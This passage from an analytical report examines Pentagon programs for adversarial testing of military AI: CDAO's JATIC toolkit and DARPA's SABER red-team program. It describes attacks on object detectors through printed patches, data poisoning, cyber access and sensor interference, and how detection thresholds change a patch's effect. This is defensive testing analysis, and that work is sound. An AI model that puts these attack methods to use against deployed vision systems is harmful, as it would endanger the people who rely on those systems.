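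The zero for responsible AI probably doesn't mean that the work ended, since HigherGov describes plans for 2026 and says that the department was consolidating the funding elsewhere. Moving the money into a larger account makes JATIC harder for outsiders to track. They would need the department's detailed budget justification, and even that may not separate JATIC from other AI services.

### A new chain of command and a new name

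In August 2025 the department put CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A defense official told MeriTalk that the move would add no layers of review and that CDAO would continue to carry out its legal duties. MeriTalk also reported that many senior leaders and technical staff had left CDAO since the second Trump administration began. It gave no figures for JATIC, which adapts research software for defense testers and needs government engineers who can judge what the contractors deliver.

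The move could help JATIC in one respect, because the same under secretary now has authority over both the shared tools and the office that writes policy for developmental testing, the stage where HEART fits best. That official could require programs to attack their models and recommend HEART for this. In May 2026, nine months after the move, the developmental test office still had no approved policy on testing AI.

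Cameron Stanley took charge of CDAO in January 2026, replacing Douglas Matty, according to ExecutiveGov. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services and had earlier run Project Maven. In November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, following a September executive order that required agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. The department said that existing programs, open solicitations and company partnerships would continue. The order doesn't require changes to existing contracts, so the new name should not affect JATIC's agreements with its contractors.

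ExecutiveGov's account of the change doesn't mention JATIC, but it lists the Maven Smart System, the War Data Platform and GenAI.mil, the department's hub for generative AI, which had 1.7 million users. In July the department had awarded Accenture $821 million for work on the War Data Platform, more than 370 times the value of Kitware's contract. A small test program can survive in such an office, and JATIC was still on the web page four months before the renaming. But Stanley told the press that the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", and its main products are AI systems for people to use, while JATIC tests AI for flaws.

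### Did shared tools change what testers do?

The main argument that JATIC improved practice is that it made adversarial testing much easier. In 2022, a defense tester who wanted to attack a detector had to install a research testbed or work directly with ART. By 2026, a tester could install HEART with one command, add an attack to an ordinary MAITE evaluation and get a record of the settings with the score.

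Programs had also asked for shared tools, according to a survey that CDAO cited in its February 2024 presentation. CDAO continued to fund the work and put attack software in the same package, JATIC, as tools for measuring accuracy and checking labels. A tester who came to JATIC for one of those tools would at least learn that the attack software existed.

All of this is evidence that the tools are available, but stronger evidence suggests that demand for them is low. No rule requires the tools, CDAO has published no count of JATIC's users, and nearly all the public bug reports on armory-library came from its own developers. CDAO's list of lessons from helping real programs did not include deliberate attacks. In early 2025, two years after JATIC began, DOT&E still reported that testers lacked the tools and expertise for AI.

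The DOT&E complaint needs careful reading, because its annual report covers operational tests of major weapons, while JATIC covers only models on their own. Developmental testers could have HEART and know how to use it while operational testers still lacked a way to stage a realistic deception on a range. The missing user count is also weaker evidence than it looks, since a few dozen skilled testers could matter more than thousands of casual users.

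JATIC probably made adversarial testing cheaper for people who already wanted to do it, but it is doubtful that it persuaded anyone else. Programs under pressure to deliver quickly have little reason to look for weaknesses that nobody requires them to find, even with a free tool.

### What unpublished testing could hide

Programs have good reasons not to publish these results. If a program reported that a particular patch hides vehicles from a particular drone, an enemy could copy the patch. Even a report that no patch worked would reveal which ones the testers had tried. JATIC's server is closed to the public, and PyPI's download counts don't include downloads within classified networks. The Department of War also requested nearly $9.0 billion for classified defense-wide research programs in fiscal 2027 without describing any of them in the exhibit. Some of those programs may well test vision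 models against deception with tools unknown to the public.

Suppose that each program that uses HEART, Armory or ART has a 10% chance of leaving a public trace, such as a line in a solicitation, a conference paper or a job advertisement. The chance that none left a trace would be $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, if 10 programs used the tools, and $0.9^{50}$, or 0.5%, if 50 did. So a complete search that found nothing would be strong evidence against routine use, but would be consistent with a handful of users. This calculation assumes that programs decide independently what to publish, which would be false if a department-wide order kept tests with these tools secret. It also assumes that somebody has searched everywhere a trace might be, including the contract files of Maven and Project Linchpin.

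Some evidence would be safe to publish. CDAO could say how many programs have run an attack with JATIC's tools without naming the programs or giving any scores. A contract can require a detector to keep a stated accuracy under attack while the attack's details stay in a classified annex. Congress could also ask CDAO for the number, since its members and cleared staff can read reports closed to the public.

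## SABER and the testing of whole fielded systems

In January 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program to attack complete military systems and measure the effect. The announcement came ten months after Matt Turek said that DARPA had provided GARD tools to CDAO. DARPA's first notice, *Future Program* (2025), justifies SABER on the grounds that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems therefore "remain unknown".

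### What DARPA said nobody knew

The solicitation, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), followed on March 12. In it, the agency objected that research on attacks commonly assumes the attacker already has the model's parameters and can control its input exactly. A real adversary has to obtain the parameters, and weather, glare, camera movement and the sensor's processing can alter any change to the scene before it reaches the model. DARPA concluded that published results set "a large upper bound" on what attacks can do, and that nobody knew how close a real attack would come to it.

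The danger could therefore be smaller than the research suggests. DARPA worried about that too, because alarming laboratory results might make the department less willing to adopt AI.

But the upper bound applies only to attacks on the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who wrote the 2022 briefing on levels of access and now manages SABER, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had been "overly focused on the model". An adversary might also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the data that engineers use for retraining. A whole system can be harder or easier to attack than its model alone.

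*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for possible bidders, compares AI testing with ordinary cybersecurity testing, which the Pentagon does in six phases. For AI, Bastian showed only rough versions of the first three phases, ending with "isolated" searches for vulnerabilities. The last three, in which testers attack the system, had no AI counterpart. He also said that the department lacked adequate tools, attack procedures, test grounds, and guidelines for certifying red teams.

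HEART and armory-library look for weaknesses in a model on its own, so they fit the isolated searches in Bastian's third phase. His account doesn't contradict Turek's, because CDAO had limited JATIC to model testing from the start. But if Bastian was right, nothing that CDAO received had given operational testers a way to attack an AI-enabled system in the field. DOT&E's manual, which requires evasion in live-fire testing, had taken effect seven weeks before DARPA's first notice, so the department required this testing before it had adequate tools to do it.

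These claims need some discounting, because an agency asking for proposals has a reason to stress the gap it wants to fill. Bastian's slides say that assessment of these systems "does not exist", while the program page, DARPA's *SABER*, says there is "limited ability" to do it and calls the risks "largely unknown". The page's weaker claim is easier to accept, since a public slide would not mention classified tests.

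### A red team with four kinds of means

SABER's red team combines four kinds of means, which DARPA abbreviates as PACE:

- **Physical:** changes to the scene, such as printed patches.
- **Adversarial AI:** inputs or training data designed to mislead a model.
- **Cyber:** access through computers and networks.
- **Electronic warfare:** use of the electromagnetic spectrum, for example to disturb a sensor.

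Whatever method the team uses, its attack must work through the AI. For example, the team could break into a vehicle's computer and alter the model so that the vehicle steers badly. Taking over the steering directly is outside SABER's scope because ordinary cyber testing already covers it. SABER covers only models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and excludes generative AI.

The program's hypothesis is that a red team can assess battlefield systems more effectively if it has state-of-the-art PACE techniques and tools, and new procedures for combining them. Research contractors supply the techniques, and one contractor combines them in a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans the exercises and carries out the attacks. The "blue" teams are groups that already have an AI-enabled system and lend it for testing. DARPA wanted systems that the military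 could deploy within one to three years, so some may not be in use yet.

SABER lasts 24 months, and contracts with two performers began on February 1, 2026. If DARPA has kept to its plan, the program's dates are as follows.

| Months | Work | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | February to May 2026 |
| 5–13 | Exercise 1: a ground vehicle that drives itself | June 2026 to February 2027 |
| 14–22 | Exercise 2: a helicopter-style drone that flies itself | March to November 2027 |
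| 23–24 | Final reports and handover | December 2027 and January 2028 |

Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment sets a baseline using only existing tools, and the later ones introduce the contractors' new techniques. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow the vehicle on its way to a goal. In the second, it tries to make the drone fail at missions such as reconnaissance.

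This design will make the hypothesis hard to judge. By the ninth month the red team will know the vehicle much better than in the first, so a higher score could come from practice as well as from better tools. A second team with the same practice and only the old tools would separate the two effects, but DARPA's plan doesn't include one.

The solicitation says the red team will get no passwords or model parameters in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box access. That comparison could be the most useful result for model testers, because it would show how much a white-box score exaggerates the threat from an enemy who knows less.

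### How SABER scores an attack

GARD's scores rose when a defense improved. SABER's score, AI red team effectiveness or ARTE, rises when the attack improves:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when not under attack. (GARD used the same letter for an accuracy.) If a vehicle averages 20 miles an hour normally and 12 under attack, $P$ is 0.6. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ sum to 1, and DARPA may change them between exercises. The targets are increases of 10% over the baseline in the third month, 20% in the sixth and 40% in the ninth.

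The team can meet these targets without doing any more damage. With equal weights, a baseline of $P = 0.8$ and $T = C = 1$ gives an ARTE of 1.07. If the team cuts time and cost by 40% and the vehicle slows as much as before, ARTE rises to 1.5, the full 40% increase.

The weights can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In a hypothetical comparison, one attack stops the vehicle but takes the maximum time and money, and the other is quick and cheap but has no effect.

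| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, 60% weight on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the vehicle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Has no effect | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In this case the working attack scores higher only if performance has a weight above about 47%. Bastian's slides sketch a "feasible region" for the three quantities, which could exclude useless attacks, but they give no values for it. A rise in ARTE alone doesn't show whether the system is more vulnerable than DARPA first thought or the red team has become more efficient, so the three components have to be reported with the score.

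DARPA told bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense". The red team will share its findings with the blue teams, but the blue teams will have to pay for repairs from other funds.

### Who has the contracts

DARPA had expected to start in early November 2025, about three months before the first known contracts took effect. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists an award to Lockheed Martin worth up to $4.7 million, and its *HR001126CE030* (2026) lists one to BAE Systems worth up to $3.9 million. Both contracts end on January 31, 2028, and both records show 51 bids. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE's work covers all four kinds of means and that more awards might follow.

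In May Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attack techniques and take part in field tests. The three awards total about $12.6 million. Neither the contract records nor the announcements name the company that will build the combined toolkit.

Kitware also worked on JATIC, so at least one company has experience with both programs. The evidence for shared software is much weaker. DARPA's solicitation doesn't mention GARD, ART, Armory, HEART or JATIC. ART's documentation is among the picture credits on the slide where Bastian says that no adequate tools exist for operational red-teaming, so he evidently knew of the library and thought it insufficient for this purpose.

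The red team could still use ART, perhaps by including its attacks in the new toolkit. The baseline experiments depend on existing tools, which DARPA asked companies about in a separate request for information. No public evidence shows that anyone on the program has chosen ART.

DARPA scheduled the first two experiments for June and August 2026. Kitware's announcement predates both and includes no results. Later results may not become public, because SABER's contractors need DARPA's approval to publish, unlike GARD's researchers, and people at the exercises need at least a Secret clearance.

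### One drone, two kinds of test

The solicitation's example is a drone that uses an object detector to identify targets, so the Army's hypothetical scouting drone is a fair test case. In a HEART run, its detector found the vehicle in 850 of 1,000 untouched pictures and in 300 of the same pictures with a patch added. The table compares what such a run covers with what a red team could learn by flying the drone over a range.

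| | Model test | System test |
|---|---|---|
| Worst change within a stated limit | Thousands of pictures, with exact control | Only what the red team can deliver |
| Lens, glare and sensor processing | Only as recorded in the stored pictures | The drone's own camera, in the conditions of the day |
| Motion, distance and angle | Only if the tester simulates them | Change throughout the flight |
| Many frames in a row | Usually scores each picture alone | Shows whether the drone finds and keeps the target |
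| Thermal camera | Needs a separate model test | Works alongside the ordinary camera |
| Operator | Absent | Can notice the problem, or trust the screen |
| Retraining data and data links | Outside the test | Open to attack, if the exercise includes them |
| New version of the model | Automatic rerun | Another trip to the range |

The same model, with the same HEART score on single pictures, can produce very different results in flight depending on how the drone's software handles detections. Suppose the model has an independent 30% chance of detecting the patched vehicle in each of ten frames. If the software alerts the operator after one detection, the operator gets an alert $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97%, of the time, and the patch hardly matters. But many systems suppress brief detections to avoid false alarms. If the software needs three detections in five frames, the chance of an alert within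 those frames falls to 16%, compared with 97% for the unpatched vehicle.

Real frames aren't independent either, because the printed patch stays on the vehicle. A patch that defeats the detector in one frame will probably defeat it in the next. As the drone approaches, the patch fills more of the picture and, as MITRE's photographs suggest, may work better. A flight would show how close the drone has to come before it first reports the vehicle and how long it then tracks it.

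The drone's second camera may help, because a pattern printed in colored ink may not show up on a thermal sensor. If the software accepts a detection from either camera, the thermal camera can make up for the one that was fooled, but if both must agree, the patch only has to fool one. DARPA told bidders that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors.

The operator is the hardest part to simulate. DARPA plans to judge the red team partly by how much it degrades the decisions of a person "on the loop", who supervises the system and can step in. An operator watching the video may see a vehicle that the detector missed, while one watching several drones may look only where the software draws a box. The mission could therefore succeed with one operator and fail with the other, even though the stored pictures are identical.

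System tests have weaknesses of their own. The 300 detections in 1,000 pictures give a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 33% for the detection rate under that attack. If the Army could afford only 20 flights and the drone succeeded on 10, the interval for its success rate would be about 27% to 73%. When a flight fails, the cause may be the patch, the light or a fault unrelated to the attack. As in a model test, a failed attack is also weak evidence that the system is robust.

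The drone's testers would do best to run the model test first. It is cheap, can be part of every delivery, and can show which attacks are worth printing. The testers can then use their range time for what only a flight can test. If a patch succeeds in HEART but fails on the range, they have a reason to rank the flaw lower, but they should check whether the patch works in different light or at a shorter distance.

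### The next step or a sign of a gap

One reading of SABER is that DARPA moved on because basic research had gone far enough. GARD worked on models and defenses and excluded military systems. DARPA's SABER solicitation calls operational testing "the next step" after the laboratory research on attacks. The contracts are for applied research, and the BAE award notice, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), describes technology beyond the current state of the art. On this reading, the absence of such operational tests in 2025 doesn't reflect badly on CDAO, since nobody yet knew how to do them well. The order of events fits, but calling SABER a planned successor goes too far, because the solicitation never mentions GARD.

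The other reading is that adversarial testing had not become routine. If operational testers had regularly been attacking AI-enabled systems, DARPA could have learned from them, and Bastian could hardly have told a room of defense contractors that the capability didn't exist. His slides also describe drones and gun turrets with AI in use "without knowing the risks". Bastian was responsible for DARPA's new work on the subject, and he held this view more than a year after JATIC began and after at least one round of CDAO guidance.

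The second reading is well supported for operational testing but poorly supported for model testing. Bastian did not discuss how many programs ran ART or HEART on a detector during development, and his argument would hold even if a few dozen had. In DARPA's March 2025 release *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield*, he said that he wanted red-teaming to influence how the department buys, tests, fields and maintains AI systems, which suggests that he did not think it already did.

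SABER also has a different route into the department. DARPA named DOT&E, Cyber Command and the Army office that supplies simulation and training equipment as likely recipients. The list, which DARPA said was incomplete, does not include CDAO. DOT&E is the natural choice for operational testing, although Hegseth ordered its staff cut two months after DARPA published the solicitation. A small office may be able to adopt a finished toolkit, but it will have trouble maintaining a team that can invent new attacks, which is what Bastian wants to leave in place.

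The baseline experiments could help decide between the two readings, because they show what a capable team can do to a real vehicle with tools that existed before SABER. If those tools already slow the vehicle badly, the department could have run useful field tests earlier. If they barely affect it, DARPA was right that the laboratory methods needed more work before operational testers could use them.
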